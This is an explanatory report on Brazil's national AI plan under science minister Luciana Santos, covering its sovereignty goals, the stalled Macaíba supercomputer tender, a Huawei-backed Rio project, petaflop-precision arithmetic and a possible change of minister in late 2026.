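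Santos did not warn in either the interview or the hearing that people might lose control of AI. In June 2026 Lula called AI a monster that may escape human control, which is much stronger than anything she is known to have said. He said this almost two years after her two main statements, so she may have changed her mind since, but there is no good reason to attribute his view to her. When she talks about control, she means Brazil's control over its data and infrastructure. This is a different issue, because a country could own all of its computers and still fail to control the AI systems that run on them.

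### G20, BRICS and the summit in India

Brazil had the chance to shape international discussions of AI as president of the G20 in 2024 and of BRICS in 2025, but Santos's own contribution is hard to establish. The G20 leaders' declaration of November 2024 has a passage on AI, and in July 2025 the BRICS leaders adopted a separate statement calling for the United Nations to have a central role in governing it. Many governments negotiated both texts, so neither shows what she argued for.

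Her ministry took part in the BRICS work. Henrique Miguel, the head of SETAD, spoke for the ministry at a high-level forum on AI that Brazil organised with China. Environment Africa Magazine reports that he presented the PBIA there. The Brazilian side wanted closer cooperation on semiconductors, language models, quantum technology and data management, which are mostly ways to build capacity. The forum's two main documents dealt with the prospects for AI in BRICS countries and with AI products and uses.

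At a Senate hearing in 2024, Santos mentioned an agreement with the supercomputing centre in Barcelona, which would help Brazil develop technologies it had not yet mastered. A member of the public also asked whether Brazil was working with other countries on AI policy, but she did not return to the subject in her closing answers.

In February 2026 Santos spoke on a panel at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Udaya News' *Brazil unveils AI strategy focused on social inclusion, digital sovereignty* (2026) quotes her on the plan's goal of promoting AI in Brazil and directing it towards the country's economic, environmental and cultural challenges. The article also gives the plan's funding period as four years instead of five. The mistake may be the news agency's, since she had given the Senate the right figure in 2024.

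In New Delhi, Lula and the foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, gave the warnings about global governance, not Santos. Vieira said that AI needed global rules and that "we cannot repeat the mistakes of the past". Lula said that global governance of AI was strategically important because the technology was advancing quickly while cooperation between countries was in dangerous retreat.

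## Sovereignty, supercomputers and the plan's execution, 2025 to December 2026

When the plan launched in 2024, Santos's case for AI sovereignty was mainly about Brazil's data and a national cloud to hold it. By August 2026 she was talking mainly about computers. Vilela's *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (2026) quotes her at the announcement of a new supercomputer: "We will reduce our dependence." She added that 60 per cent of Brazil's processing happens abroad and could now happen at home, though it is unclear whether she meant AI processing or all computing.

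Brazil can control its data, machines, models or chips without controlling the other three. A hospital can keep its records on a server in Brasília and still send them to an American model for analysis. A university can train a Portuguese-language model on rented computers abroad, then lose access to them when the money runs out. The state can own a supercomputer and still depend on its maker for updates and spare parts. Even a country with its own data, models and machines has to buy its next chips from one of the very few companies that make good ones.

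### From one machine to two

Santos Dumont, the supercomputer that the CCT wanted to lift into the world's top five, began operating in 2015 with 1.1 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) and reached 5.1 in 2019, according to Pesquisa FAPESP. In March 2024, four months before the PBIA's launch, the LNCC agreed to pay the French-owned company Eviden US$19.4 million for the machine's latest upgrade, which was to add 17 petaflops, according to LNCC's *Expansão do Supercomputador Santos Dumont*. Petrobras was to cover the cost of about R$100 million. Vilela now puts the machine at 27 petaflops, about five more than the old and new parts combined, so the figures may not count the same things.

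Work on the plan's own machine started much later. In September 2025 the LNCC appointed eight specialists, six of its own and two from universities, to write the requirements for an AI supercomputer, according to MCTI (2025). The machine was now a separate purchase rather than an upgrade of Santos Dumont. In April 2026 ministry officials visited a possible site in Macaíba, near Natal in the north-eastern state of Rio Grande do Norte, according to the Santos Dumont Institute's *AI Supercomputer* (2026).

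On 12 August 2026 Santos said that the government had rewritten the PBIA. It would buy two supercomputers instead of one, an American and a Chinese machine that would both rank among the world's ten most powerful, according to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil to order two supercomputers, one from each superpower*. Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026) put the cost at R$2 billion, and a Meio News article with the same title (2026) put it higher. The plan's final text, a year earlier, had still aimed for a machine in the top five.

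### The package of 20 August

Eight days later Lula announced the details in Rio Grande do Norte. About R$1 billion would pay for a supercomputer at a science park in Macaíba, which the LNCC would run for companies, universities, research institutions and governments. Lula said that other states had wanted the machine and that he chose Rio Grande do Norte because of regional inequality. The state also leads Brazil in wind power.

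Another R$1.276 billion over five years would go to computing infrastructure in Rio de Janeiro. Brazil's national education and research network (RNP) is to develop it with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek. A month earlier, Brazil had signed the founding document of a new AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai.

Lusa's *Brazil* (2026) puts the total at R$2.2 billion, while Chakraborty's *Brazil Announces $444M AI Investment Plan* (2026), which relays Reuters, puts it at R$2.3 billion. The difference probably comes from the price of the Macaíba machine, which is R$959 million in the tender documents but R$1.06 billion in Grupo de Diarios América's *Amd quer fornecer chips para supercomputador do brasil* (2026), an article from the newspaper O Globo. Adding the Rio project to each price gives R$2.24 billion or R$2.34 billion. The headline of Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia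 R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026) gives a total of R$2.5 billion, but the two sums beneath it add up to only a little over R$2.3 billion.

The FNDCT is to pay for both projects in phases. Even the lower total is about a quarter more than the R$1.8 billion the PBIA set aside for its supercomputer, and equals about 40 per cent of all FNDCT grants in the plan.

The Chinese project is a cooperation agreement due to start in July 2027, while the Macaíba machine goes through a tender. Vilela, Lusa and Chakraborty report the government's claim that the Macaíba machine will be among the world's top ten for AI. None of them gives a speed or ranking for the one in Rio, so it is doubtful whether Brazil is still getting the second top-ten machine Santos described on 12 August.

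### What 7,200 petaflops means

The government expects the Macaíba machine to reach 7,200 petaflops, nominally 267 times Santos Dumont's 27. The two speeds are comparable only if they refer to the same numerical precision, which is the number of bits the computer uses for each number. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits (FP64). AI models can manage with 16, 8 or even 4, and AI chips calculate far faster at these lower precisions.

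The table uses Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, as a yardstick. Its figures are based on the chip's approximate peak speeds and assume 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including a share of the server's power.

| Precision | One chip, in petaflops | Chips needed for 7,200 petaflops | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 0.037 | about 195,000 | 350 MW |
| FP16 | 2.25 | 3,200 | 5.8 MW |
| FP8 | 4.5 | 1,600 | 2.9 MW |
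| FP4 | 9 | 800 | 1.4 MW |

FACC's *Termo de Referência* (2026), which sets the tender's technical terms, limits the whole installation to 3 megawatts, including storage and networking. That is too little power to reach 7,200 petaflops at FP64 or, with B200 chips, at FP16. The figure probably refers to FP8 or FP4, or to the doubled speeds that chipmakers advertise for calculations in which half the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the winning bidder may need fewer of them.

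The TOP500 list ranks computers by how fast they solve a large system of equations in FP64. At that precision, 1,600 B200 chips would have a theoretical peak of about 60 petaflops, while the tenth-ranked computer in late 2025 scored about 240. If Santos Dumont's 27 petaflops are also FP64, as is usual for a scientific computer, the new machine would be about twice as fast at that precision.

Brazil's computer would rank higher on a list based on AI speed, but not if the list included private companies' computers. Elon Musk's xAI already had about 200,000 AI chips at its Memphis site in 2025. Santos's claim that Brazil's computer will be among the ten most powerful in the world could be true only of a much narrower list, such as publicly owned AI computers, and even then it looks optimistic.

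The terms that FACC and the LNCC signed on 19 August, the day before Lula's announcement, do not mention the 7,200 petaflops that the government advertised or set any minimum speed for AI work. Bidders have to report results on MLPerf, a set of standard tests that includes training and running language models. On each test the best bidder gets full marks and the others get a proportion. This is a sensible way to compare offers, and MLPerf is a better guide to a machine's usefulness than theoretical peak speed. But a lone bidder would get full marks on every test however slow its machine was.

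### The stalled tender

FACC, a private foundation that supports the LNCC, is buying the machine on the laboratory's behalf. It planned to receive bids on 8 October, then moved the date to 4 November, after the presidential run-off. Queiroz (2026), in *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo*, found nothing in the documents to suggest an electoral motive. On 29 October FACC suspended the tender again to consolidate the technical specifications. It had still not set a new date on 3 November, according to Queiroz's *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027* (2026).

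Once FACC republishes the documents, bidders must have another 35 working days. Even if FACC had republished them on 4 November, that period would have lasted until about Christmas, so the supplier will almost certainly be chosen in 2027. In August the government still expected the machine to be running by the end of 2027. The terms allow 520 days for delivery, so a supplier that signed on 1 March 2027 could deliver as late as August 2028, in the last year of the plan, and testing would follow. Even delivery within the 360 days that the scoring favours would take until late February 2028.

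The delay follows large changes to the rules. Technical merit originally counted for 70 per cent of the score and price for 30. A correction kept the 70 per cent, cut price to 10 and gave the other 20 to production in Brazil. Under the original price formula, a bid 25 per cent more expensive than the cheapest would have lost six points; with the new weight, it would lose two. Local production could easily decide the result, yet Queiroz found the correction unclear on how to score it.

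He also found that the technical terms require a performance guarantee of at least 10 per cent of the contract, while the draft contract requires 5 per cent, a difference of about R$48 million. FACC was probably right to stop and fix such contradictions, because a losing bidder could have used them to challenge the result. It is less clear why FACC published the documents with these contradictions in them.

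Competition may be limited. The rules ban consortia, which makes one company responsible for everything but could exclude companies that need to combine their skills. Santos also unwisely told the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo in August, before anyone had submitted a bid, that she expected Nvidia to supply the machine. Unnamed officials told Reuters the same.

The tender is formally open to any chipmaker, but its software list names several Nvidia products as examples, including CUDA, the software layer on which most AI work on Nvidia chips depends. Bidders may offer an equivalent, but FACC will disqualify them if they cannot prove that it works as well. AMD, Nvidia's smaller American rival, still wants to take part through computer makers such as HP, Lenovo and Dell. Its head in Brazil told O Globo that the company had given information to Santos's ministry while officials were preparing the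 tender. O Globo puts Nvidia's share of the market at 80 to 90 per cent and AMD's at 5 per cent.

### One dependence or two

If Brazil moves its computing from foreign clouds to machines that run on Nvidia or Huawei chips, it may only be exchanging one dependence for another. Chakraborty quotes Lula's government as replying that "the strategy is not to depend on a single company, technology or country."

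With suppliers from two rival countries, Brazil is unlikely to lose all its new computing power at once. But software written for Nvidia chips must be adapted to run on Huawei's, so Brazil will need engineers who know both. The two machines are also not full substitutes. The government wants to use the Rio infrastructure mainly to develop large language models. If that project starts on time and the Macaíba machine is delayed until 2028, Brazil's national language model could depend largely on its Chinese partners for about a year.

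The terms of the Macaíba tender may do more for sovereignty than having two suppliers:

- The supplier may not send any data out of the system, or install any update remotely, without the buyer's permission.
- It must be possible to export every model trained on the machine in an open format and run it on other companies' hardware. A bid that fails this test is out.
- Brazil gets a permanent licence for the essential software.
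- At least half of the technical training must cover skills that don't depend on the supplier's hardware.

If FACC enforces these conditions, Brazil would have real control over its data and models and a good deal of control over the machine.

Until the machine arrives, the supplier must lend Brazil at least 5 per cent of the promised capacity so that work on language models can begin. FACC's correction extended the deadline for providing this capacity from 90 to 180 days and allowed the supplier to provide it remotely, including through a cloud service. Queiroz points out that the documents do not clearly require the computers used for this to be in Brazil. Work on the programme's first models could therefore begin on foreign servers, although the programme is meant to end foreign processing.

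Chips are the weakest part of the argument. The points for local production reward companies that carry out certain manufacturing steps in Brazil. As Queiroz argues, foreign companies could still design and control the AI chips, whoever assembles the servers. If the United States or China blocked exports of spare parts or next-generation chips, a Brazilian assembly line would not help much.

The government's long-term answer is RISC-V, an open standard for chip design that anyone can use without paying for a licence. The Eldorado Institute in Campinas will lead the work with partners in Barcelona, and the ministry expects it to take 10 to 15 years. The CCT had wanted Brazilian AI chips within 24 months. The new estimate is much more believable, but it means Brazil will probably depend on foreign chips for the whole working life of both computers.

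The government's strategy makes Brazil harder to cut off, though not self-sufficient. A foreign company would find it much harder to switch off a Brazilian-owned computer in Macaíba than to close a cloud account, at least if the ban on unauthorised remote updates holds.

### The rest of the plan and the money

The rest of the August package was also mostly agreements and intentions. The CCT had wanted a robust Portuguese language model within 12 months of starting. Two years after the launch, a national model was still one of the things the Rio project was supposed to develop.

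The Ministry of Management, the state IT company Serpro, the development bank BNDES and the industrial development agency ABDI signed an agreement to design a "Brazilian Cloud" for data storage. The government describes it as a public-private partnership. Under the PBIA, only public bodies or state companies were to manage the sovereign cloud. Private partners could bring money and expertise, but the agreement makes it less clear who would control the data.

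The government also said that the Federal University of Minas Gerais would run the national centre for algorithmic transparency. The CCT's deadline for setting it up had been 120 days, but in August 2026 the government was still announcing plans to create it.

Santos said the supercomputer tender would lead to 5,000 Brazilians being trained in five years. The August terms require only a programme able to train at least 1,000 specialists in three years and a 320-hour course for 40 engineers, which the buyer can run up to four times. The other 3,800 or so places would have to come from more generous bids or from other programmes.

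Finep has signed an agreement with FACC worth R$960 million, valid until August 2030. The amount is about 4 per cent of the PBIA's total. The supplier is to receive a third of the price when it signs the contract, a third when the LNCC finally accepts the machine and a third a year later. No contract had been signed by early November, so no supplier had received any of the purchase price.

Without published budget codes, outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the total R$23 billion the government has spent. The full sum, about US$4.4 billion at the August 2026 exchange rate, is modest by the industry's standards. O Globo values a single data centre project that OpenAI has announced in Argentina at US$25 billion.

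### A possible new minister

In early October, Queiroz warned that a victory for Flávio Bolsonaro, Lula's opponent in the 25 October run-off, would leave suppliers unsure whether the next government wanted the supercomputer. Lula's re-election removed most of that doubt, but Santos may not be the minister who completes the purchase.

On 2 December, JC's *Lula quer João Campos no comando de Ciência e Tecnologia* (2026), a story from the Estadão news agency, reported that Lula wants João Campos to head the ministry in his next term. Campos is a former mayor of Recife, Santos's home city, and leads the Brazilian Socialist Party (PSB), one of Lula's allies. He lost October's election for governor of Pernambuco. His father, Eduardo Campos, was science minister during Lula's first term.

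Lula reportedly wants Campos for the post but has not appointed him. Estadão attributes Lula's preference to his wish to bring party presidents into the cabinet and widen his support in Congress, and does not suggest that he is unhappy with Santos's work. It also reports that the ministry will gain importance and that Lula intends to create a Brazilian AI focused on the country's priorities. If Campos takes over in January, he will probably inherit a supercomputer tender without a supplier and have about six months to prepare for the start of the Chinese project in Rio.
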